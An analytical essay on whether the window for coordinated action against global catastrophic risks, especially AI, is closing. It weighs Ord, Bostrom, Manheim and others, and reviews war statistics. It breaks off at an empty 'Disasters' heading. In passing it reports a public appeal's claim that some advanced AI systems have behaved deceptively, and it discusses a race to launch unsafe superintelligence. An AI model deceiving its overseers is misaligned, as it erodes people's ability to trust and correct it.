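# Is the Window for Coordinated Action on AI and Other Global Risks Closing? The Case for Acting Now and the Case for Waiting

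## What it means to say the window is closing

Since the first atomic bomb, some scientists, philosophers and officials have argued that humanity has the means to ruin its own future and limited time to bring them under control. The argument began with nuclear weapons and now extends to climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Its defenders often speak of a closing window, meaning that governments can still act together against the worst dangers but soon will not be able to.

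The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, says governments must act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". It warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, and that people will find it harder to keep meaningful control in the coming years. It calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning limits that no AI developer may cross. Some officials now set their own deadlines. On 23 November 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

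A workable definition of a window for coordinated action is a period in which the parties who must consent can still agree on an effective measure and carry it out, with sacrifices they will accept. Coordinated action here means restraint or protection that works only if several states or companies adopt it together. A window can close without any catastrophe. More countries may acquire a technology, so that more of them have to consent. Restraint may require greater sacrifices as industries and armies come to depend on the technology. Or the measure may stop working, for instance because equipment that once filled a large, visible plant now fits in a garage. A window can also reopen if a scare makes governments willing to make sacrifices they had refused.

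### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an early version of the claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors. He also thought that if they acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) collects these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it.

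The usual name for the idea, the "time of perils", comes from *Pale Blue Dot*, by the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994). Sagan imagined a course of events that might repeat itself on many planets. Intelligent life evolves, discovers the laws of nature and quickly acquires the power to save and to take lives on a vast scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. On Earth, he argued, the same technology has for the first time enabled a species both to wipe itself out and to travel to other planets. Both abilities arrived within a few centuries in the planet's 4.5-billion-year history, so a visitor arriving at a random moment would have less than one chance in ten million of landing in those centuries.

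Sagan also gave examples of dangers that went unrecognized for decades. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans) in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists did not discover that these chemicals attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but researchers did not understand the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan inferred from such delays that people have probably created, or will soon create, other dangers that nobody has yet noticed. The inference is reasonable. If he is right, the danger is greater than it looks, but people at any given moment are also poor judges of what they ought to restrain.

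Ord (2020) gives the fullest statement in *The Precipice*. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adopts Sagan's diagnosis that humanity's power has grown enormously while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He dates the perilous period from the first atomic explosion and expects it to last no more than a few centuries, since humanity must either reduce the risk or eventually succumb to it. His best guess is that the twentieth century carried about a one in a hundred chance of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. He puts existential risk in the present century at one in six. He concedes that such figures cannot be precise, because the risks are too complex for simple mathematics and, being unprecedented, have no long-run frequency. He argues that humanity must start work now because it cannot recover from extinction, and so cannot wait for a threat to strike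 before acting, and because gaining wisdom takes time.

These writers mostly consider timescales of centuries, although Sagan said that keeping the planet habitable was a matter of "decades or even years". The recent appeals on AI use timescales of months. A perilous period of three hundred years could contain many windows, which open and close as technologies and governments change. So even a reader convinced by Ord needs a further argument to conclude that an agreement on AI must come by a particular year.

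### Four premises

The claim that this generation must act together, and soon, combines four premises:

1. The danger is rising (the danger premise).
2. The chance to coordinate against it is shrinking (the coordination premise).
3. Later people could not do the job as well (the successor premise).
4. Useful measures are available now (the remedy premise).

The danger premise usually concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity could recover. People who quote probabilities often confuse the two. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent, but he says it would be a large exaggeration to treat this as the chance of the end of humanity, because it is far from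 certain that such a war would have had that result.

Danger can rise because shocks become more frequent or more violent, or because a system becomes more fragile, meaning more prone to disproportionate damage or collapse when a shock hits. Sagan proposed settling other planets to reduce fragility. An asteroid that struck one inhabited world would probably leave the others untouched, so the same shock would do humanity much less harm.

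The coordination premise rests on the collective action problem, in which each party gains by leaving restraint to the others. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing. Yet each does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gains a lead if the rival slows down and avoids falling behind if the rival races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. President Emmanuel Macron of France came close to describing this problem at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he called for stronger oversight of AI models, acknowledged that a race to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) was already under way, and said that France intended to take part.

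President Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and that it rejected any global scheme to control the technology. Such opposition is a different obstacle from distrust. Inspections and penalties can help parties that want joint restraint but distrust one another, though they do little to bring in a party that does not want restraint.

The successor premise is the least obvious of the four, since later people will presumably know more. This gives a reason to wait, called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one has learned more. MacAskill illustrates the value of better information with a decision that yields one unit of value if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If new evidence would raise the chance of deciding correctly from 60 to 80 percent, it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 units to get that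 evidence. MacAskill applies the same calculation to passing resources on to a later person who would decide better.

The calculation assumes that the later person still gets to decide. If the opportunity disappears in the meantime with probability *p*, and a lost opportunity is worth nothing, waiting yields 0.8 × (1 − *p*). That exceeds 0.6 only when *p* is below 25 percent. So a defender of the successor premise can grant that later people will judge better, but argue that they may no longer have the choice.

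Extinction is the clearest way for that to happen. Another is lock-in, where a regime, a set of values, or some other state of affairs becomes very hard for later people to change. In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization in a terrible form with little or no value. MacAskill describes a related view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI smarter than humans could fix the values that govern the whole future. Those who fear such an outcome have a reason to act early, but also to act carefully, because a bad treaty or a powerful new authority set up in a hurry might itself prove hard to undo.

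The remedy premise holds only if the proposed measure would reduce the danger once states adopted it. In most cases the measure also needs verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. The Red Lines signatories ask for limits that are "clear and verifiable", but a need for such limits on AI would not show that anyone can supply them.

### How the premises come apart

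Each of these premises can be true while another is false. But public appeals tend to present them as a single claim, and a reader who accepts the danger is likely to accept the rest too.

MacAskill notes that if extinction risk were high but nobody could reduce it, the time-of-perils view would be of historical interest but have no bearing on what to do. Or the danger might grow while coordination becomes easier. Something like this happened with the ozone layer. About fifteen years after scientists discovered what CFCs do to it, a worldwide ban on their production was going into effect. Sagan, who tells that story, also thought people in 1994 were much readier to recognize the dangers before them than they had been a decade earlier. Coordination can become harder, too, even if the danger doesn't grow. If the yearly chance of an accident with a dangerous pathogen stayed flat while the number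 of countries with laboratories able to cause one grew from five to fifty, an agreement would need fifty signatures instead of five.

MacAskill argues that even if opportunities shrink, later people could accomplish more with them, because what a person can achieve depends on knowledge as well as circumstances, and later people could have better science and better moral understanding. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire human future but could not use it, having no way of knowing it existed. Mogensen (2019) makes a similar point about real history in *Doomsday rings twice*. People in the fairly recent past may have influenced which destructive technologies emerged and which institutions would manage them, but they could not see far enough ahead to do so reliably. The present generation could be in the same position with AI. If so, the danger premise and the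 coordination premise would hold, but the remedy premise would fail because people today would understand too little to act well.

A rising danger can weaken the case for treating the present as special. MacAskill observes that if the risk will be even higher in a later century, that century may matter more than this one.

The four premises are not equally necessary. A serious but steady danger would still justify haste if the chance to coordinate were disappearing. But the claim that all four are true can't be more probable than the least probable of them, so strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent. The real premises are not independent, and it can be sensible to act on much lower odds when extinction is at stake.

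### Which evidence bears on which premise

Evidence on the danger premise comes from theoretical arguments about what new technology makes possible, measurements of how well societies absorb shocks, and estimates of probability. It also includes the record of past alarms, which is poor. Ord himself quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who remarked in 1830 that earlier generations had also believed they had seen their best days, "with just as much apparent reason". That record is a good reason to distrust general predictions of decline, but it is weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct one.

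The coordination premise describes a trend, so no single observation can establish it. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for stronger international oversight of frontier AI on 21 September 2026, and that 22 political leaders endorsed it. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Their absence is evidence that they did not support this text at that time, but it does not show that they are becoming harder to persuade. Showing that requires comparisons over time, drawn from earlier agreements and current diplomacy, and forecasts of how quickly the technology will spread.

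No one can observe later generations, so the successor premise depends more on ethics, formal models of waiting, and extrapolation from the past. In his Edge talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, Ord asks which things only our generation or our children's can do to protect humanity's future. This is the right test, and it is demanding because it excludes anything our grandchildren could do equally well. But his account of history gives some support to the case for waiting. In *The Precipice*, he reports that one person in ten could read and write before the Industrial Revolution and that more than eight in ten can now. He also describes substantial improvements in moral thinking, such as the recognition of the rights of women, children and minorities. These gains are hard to reconcile with his statement that wisdom has hardly grown, unless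 wisdom means something narrower, such as the foresight and coordination he says humanity lacks. Progress in literacy or moral concern need not bring those.

The relevant evidence for the remedy premise is technical and historical: whether inspectors could detect a violation, whether comparable agreements reduced the danger they addressed, and what burdens they imposed. Political support is weak evidence for the premise. The 22 leaders proposed that UN member states explore an institution to set standards and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times notes that their statement does not specify the thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate them.

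## Arguments that new technology makes civilization easier to destroy

Most warnings that the danger is rising start from a particular threat, such as nuclear war or AI, but two writers have tried to make a more general case. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom explored the possibility that people will sooner or later invent something that civilization in its present form could not survive. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk researcher Manheim proposed that collapse might not require such an invention, because technologies that each do little harm could together leave civilization so fragile that an ordinary shock would make it collapse.

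### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest gray (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes, so the present strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

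Bostrom's main example is a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's hypothetical world, Szilard would have had to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have left dismissed physicists guessing at the reason for it. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced the ban with informers, house raids and executions on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, society disintegrates until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns when people relearn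 how to make glass.

It was not obvious in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, about $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. So the energy is cheap, and the difficulty of making the fissile material has protected the world.

The formal hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

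1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

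He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in world economic output lasting over a decade. As a share of population, such a death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

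This threshold describes a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom chose it to identify when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks some outcomes short of extinction would qualify. He mentions a stronger hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but most of his paper concerns the weaker one. Accepting the weaker hypothesis is not in itself a reason to accept a figure such as Ord's one in six for existential risk.

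### How one invention could do so much damage

The glass-and-battery bomb illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to fall within a few years.

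Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. This is a guess, but his argument depends much less on it than on whether a new weapon could let one person kill a million people or more. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many people one attacker could kill, and he treats each of the roughly four tenfold steps between a million and everyone alive as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number needed to destroy civilization lies between the old total and half of it, a gap of 0.3 of a step, or about 8 percent of the range. If his guess is ten times too high, correcting it would lower the estimated risk by about a quarter.

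Powerful governments could also devastate civilization without wanting to, if a technology rewarded whoever struck first (Type 2a). By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, especially missiles on submarines, so neither could gain much by attacking. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track, warheads were easy to destroy from a distance and launches were hard to detect. Each side would then have had to strike first or risk destruction, and fear alone might have started a war. He puts a race to build superintelligent AI in this category, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The danger premise and the coordination premise are hard to separate here, because the danger comes from the failure to coordinate.

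In a third kind of case (Type 2b), very many people each do a little damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, for example, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Bostrom also imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt that many people.

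Finally, people might cooperate, weigh the risks responsibly and still get the science wrong (Type 0). Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation and not the 1945 one. His clearest example of Type 0 is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter", though published analyses consider the chance of this negligible.

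Nearly all these scenarios are imaginary. They show that the categories are coherent, but not whether any technology we could actually invent belongs in them. Nielsen, a scientist who takes the hypothesis seriously without claiming it is true, describes a case that needs no change to the laws of physics. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. Fire is unknown there, so nobody would suspect that one could consume everything in its path. But anyone who had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could start one, because burning magnesium breaks down carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, a civilization could live in a vulnerable world for a very long time without any sign of the danger.

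Nielsen also formulates a contrasting view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He treats this and Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis as regions on a continuum. Both could be true, because Nielsen's hypothesis concerns the end of civilization and Bostrom's threshold is much lower. A technology might kill a billion and a half people in a world that was "friendly" in Nielsen's sense.

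The best evidence for a friendly world is the record so far. Bostrom himself calls the cumulative effect of invention overwhelmingly positive. Defences also improve, so a dangerous discovery might arrive in a world that can already cope with it. Nielsen notes that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws, and Bostrom accepts that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. But a defence has to be in use to work, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter a pathogen that an attacker may need to release only once. Nielsen says he assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly. He now thinks that this made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the last hundred years of science should make people doubt it.

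### Steering invention

The least intrusive remedy is to avoid inventing a technology that would destroy civilization by default (a "black ball"). Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention because it is unrealistic and, if it lasted, would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, researchers could avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks. He expects this to provide more time, but not to solve the problem where attack has a lasting advantage over defence.

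The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks society's ability to direct invention undermines Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He argues that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous, so the hypothesis's conclusion does not strictly follow. In his view, Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and looks for ways to control its products afterwards, although society could direct the process from the start. He proposes a map of possible technologies that would show where the "black balls", the inventions that would by default destroy civilization, lie before anyone reaches them. The map would not need every detail, just as a good car mechanic doesn't need to know all the tens of thousands of parts in a car, only which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

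The objection is a fair criticism of the wording, since a world that steered its research well might keep developing and never meet a black ball. But steering works only if other laboratories and states comply, and nothing in the semi-anarchic condition reliably makes them do so. Ćirković answers doubts about whether the map is feasible by citing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Auguste Comte on finding out what distant stars are made of. He admits that this does not show the problem is solvable, but puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. For a safeguard on which civilization might depend, that burden seems to belong with those who think it can work. An accurate map could also be dangerous to own. Nielsen warns that identifying a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to cause a catastrophe, may be almost enough to bring the catastrophe about.

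### Surveillance and world government

If steering fails, Bostrom sees two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

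Such a system might stop a lone attacker, but it would not restrain the state that runs it. The rivalry between nuclear powers in the first-strike scenario calls for the other remedy, global governance strong enough to make states keep agreements they have powerful reasons to break. This could be an institution that bans a weapon and inspects every country, or one that keeps an arsenal of its own. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would also be enough. A pathogen that any individual could make would require both remedies, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens would expose all the others.

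Bostrom admits that surveillance and world government carry serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from revolt and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a pernicious ideology captured it, they might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Ord counts this kind of lock-in among existential catastrophes. Even a system built in advance and left on standby would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

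Critics can go further and argue that the authority itself might be the catastrophe. A government with these powers would have to keep them, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, to hold the most destructive weapons itself and to declare any technology that threatened its position too dangerous for others. Its opponents would have no foreign country to flee to. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether security policy built around existential risk means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

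Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If he is right, surveillance could lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would drive more people into the residual and so create a need for yet more surveillance. He draws on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian movements, but has no data on how many people would react this way. And if Bostrom's reasoning about the size of the residual is right, doubling it would add only modestly to the risk. The abuse of power is a stronger objection to surveillance, because it does not depend on radicalizing anybody.

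Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operated, and could release only the information that each decision required. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Above all, he does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered. He says the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason, he says, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Although Ćirković worries about totalitarianism, he defends Bostrom on this point against critics who think Bostrom wants such measures whatever the size of the threat.

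Nielsen is uneasy about the proposal but asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as present arrangements do. He finds it encouraging that serious abuse seems rare even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen. But Apple's record is a poor guide to how a world authority would behave, because Apple has competitors, answers to courts and, as he notes, has no power of life and death over him.

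Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a vulnerability will arise in the coming century and devastate civilization unless something stops it, and that global surveillance would prevent half of such disasters. Surveillance would then lower the risk of devastation from 10 percent to 5 percent. If permanent tyranny were as bad as the disaster, surveillance would be worth having only if it had less than a 5 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny. Permanent tyranny may well be worse, since people could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities.

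Narrower measures avoid most of this gamble. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it, and that certain laboratories could run background checks on their staff. He considers these sensible first steps, but they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

### Collapse without a black ball

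Manheim replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape in search of rewards. The robot may walk into a fatal trap, which corresponds to the black ball, or it may dig so carelessly that the ground gives way. In the second case, the collapse results from everything the robot has done to the landscape, not from any single reward.

In the simplest model, a system needs every one of its *N* components, so it can be very unreliable even if each component is reliable. If component *i* fails in a given period with probability *F*<sub>*i*</sub>, independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *F*<sub>*N*</sub>). If each component has a 1 percent chance of failing, a system with ten components has a 9.6 percent chance of failing, and one with a hundred has a 63 percent chance.

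If each of the hundred components had an equally reliable backup that failed independently, the chance of both a component and its backup failing would be one in ten thousand, and the chance of the system failing would drop to about 1 percent. Complexity alone therefore does not make a system fragile. Manheim also has to explain why people would leave out the backups, or why the backups would fail at the same time.

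Part of Manheim's explanation is efficiency. Older farms depended on a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow what they lacked from a neighbour. Modern farms depend on satellites, specialized chips and distant servers. If the servers went down, a dairy farmer might not know what supplies were on hand or what the farm usually ordered, and the neighbours might be in the same position. Manheim says the risk is probably not yet critical, but that farms are becoming more dependent on these systems and losing the ability to fall back on older methods.

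Backups can also share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Manheim cites research that found 12 to 13 percent of direct suppliers to consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms relied on the same suppliers one step further back.

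Companies also don't have enough reason to correct this. A company's failure may damage many others, but the company can lose no more than its own existence, so it buys less protection than society needs. Resilience is a public good, and markets undersupply it for the same reason that they allow too much pollution. Moderate spending on safety may even make things worse. Small failures reveal weaknesses, and if engineers prevent most of these failures, people keep adding to the system until it fails on a larger scale. By then they may be unable to return to the old equipment, because they have scrapped it and the workers who knew how to use it have left.

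From this, Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He lists three assumptions and says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps trading resilience for efficiency. The second is that growth does not make resources so abundant that spare capacity costs almost nothing. The third is that weaknesses remain hard to find. For breakdowns to become a general collapse, society must also have no simpler system to fall back on, and failures must be rare enough that complexity grows faster than repairs are made. The failures must also either spread from one system to another or share a common cause.

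The claim that fragility is inevitable requires a lot to be true. Manheim considers two counterexamples. Computer networks are complex but robust because engineers designed them to be, and ecosystems are resilient because many different species can do the same job. He replies that engineers plan for the faults they expect and keep backups to a minimum, while companies tend to remove duplication because it costs money. These replies support the view that fragility is the default, but they also suggest that people could choose to avoid it.

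The two hypotheses lead to different policies. Surveillance would do little against fragility, because a fragile civilization can collapse without anyone intending harm. Manheim wants more investment in technologies that promote resilience, more thought about how each new technology might fail and what would fail with it, and a deliberate search for weak points. He grants that restrictions on technology and effective global governance would plausibly help. But if every country relied on one global authority, its mistakes would affect them all at once, which is the kind of correlated failure he warns about.

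Fragility also creates less need for joint action than pathogens do. A state can store grain or keep spare transformers without a treaty, but it cannot protect itself from a pathogen released abroad just by controlling its own laboratories. The reason to act soon is that each year of dependence on new technology makes the older methods harder to restore.

### The missing date

Neither hypothesis gives a date. Bostrom says only that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point". He regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Even if a catastrophe happened, that would not prove that one had been nearly inevitable.

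If each major invention had a one in a thousand chance of destroying civilization, there would still be a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand of them. Civilization's survival so far is therefore strong evidence against a much higher risk, but weak evidence against one that low. It may not be evidence about future inventions at all, if they differ in kind from those of the past.

Bostrom argues for preparing anyway because states need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions to carry it out, and a single reluctant country can delay the process for decades. After a vulnerability becomes obvious, states may have only days, or no time at all if some people deny the danger or nobody can explain it publicly without revealing how to exploit it. This is a good argument for starting early on protections that take long to build, particularly cheap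 ones that people could later undo. Setting a deadline for a particular agreement would require evidence about a specific technology and how fast it is spreading.

Manheim's hypothesis is easier to check against experience. He claims that civilization is losing the ability to absorb shocks it once survived. If so, shocks of a given size should do more damage as the decades pass, and researchers can look for that trend. This claim is more distinctive than a prediction of eventual disaster, which anyone can make about an unlimited future because even a constant risk accumulates. A risk of one in a thousand each year adds up to a 63 percent chance of disaster over a thousand years.

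## Measurements of whether the world is becoming more fragile

Manheim's hypothesis implies that shocks of a given size do more damage than they used to, but hardly any data set can show whether this is true. Most figures that people cite as signs of growing danger count shocks, such as wars, or record what an attacker can now do. They don't measure how well societies absorb the damage. Studies of natural disasters come closest to measuring fragility, and they mostly find that it has fallen.

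### War

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. Organized violence of every kind killed about 244,600 people, and only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 was deadlier. Using the same data, Rustad (2026) calculates in *Conflict Trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo report, that there were more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

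A few wars account for most of these deaths. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of the massacres that followed the fall of El Fasher in Sudan. Fighting among drug cartels and other non-state groups killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013. Because a few wars cause most of the deaths, the total varies widely from year to year. Davies, Engström and colleagues report in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* that it fell from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023, mainly because the war in Ethiopia ended. It rose to 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026).

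The number of conflicts is steadier, but a border clash that kills 25 people counts as much as the invasion of Ukraine. The number also rises when one country fights several opponents. Rustad notes that Israel alone was involved in three international conflicts in 2025.

Longer records make it easier to assess whether a run of good or bad years reflects a lasting change. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines this question for the "long peace", the relative scarcity of large wars between states since 1945. It uses 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A companion chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), defines large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 2.7 years on average from 1914 to 1939, and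 every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

Clauset then built a model in which the risk of war never changes. It keeps the dates on which the 95 wars began, but gives each war a size drawn at random from the actual sizes. Of the simulated histories, 62 percent contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, so the long peace is not by itself evidence that something changed after 1945. About 11 percent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

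Clauset also ran the model forward and found that large wars would have to stay as rare as they have been since 1940 for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an implausible explanation. The wait would have been only a few decades shorter even if no large war had broken out anywhere after 2003. The war in Ukraine has since exceeded his threshold for a large war more than three times over in 2025 alone. He told Nautilus that a model that included where wars were fought and by whom might shorten the wait somewhat.

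The wait is so long because wars vary enormously in size. The median war in the record killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Clauset finds that the sizes of wars above about 7,000 deaths fit a power law in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.53</sup>. The chance of a war with at least *x* deaths is then proportional to *x*<sup>−0.53</sup>, so a tenfold increase in *x* makes such wars only about 3.4 times as rare.

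Clauset illustrates this by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would stand 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people one by one might see a long run of tiny ones and conclude that people were getting shorter, until a single giant changed the average. Similarly, a constant risk of war often produces decades of only moderate wars, so those decades cannot by themselves show that the risk has fallen, nor can five bad years show that it has risen. If the risk is constant, the model gives a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years.

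There have been so few large wars that the test could easily miss a real improvement, and Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the full range of war sizes, not only the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a shift toward less deadly wars. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* reviews several attempts to find such a shift. One team also identified 1950, but found another shift in 1910 and possible ones in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. Another team found a decline from 1950 only when it divided battle deaths by world population.

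Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by population because it assumes that each additional person adds equally to the violence, wherever that person lives. Because world population has grown so much, even a constant number of deaths will look like a decline. This is a good objection if the question is whether the causes of war have changed. But Bostrom defines devastation partly as the death of a share of humanity, and by that standard a war that kills ten million people is a smaller threat in a world of eight billion than in one of two billion.

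The recent rise in conflicts between states may matter more than the record total, because each one could escalate into a very large war. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in wars from 1946 to 2008. A conflict was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier within a year as to shrink by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but wars between states remained at risk of growing further. The early death toll of a new conflict between states is therefore a poor guide to its final one. The estimate of how these conflicts escalate is rough, however, because it is based on only 18 that lasted more than a year.

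### Disasters

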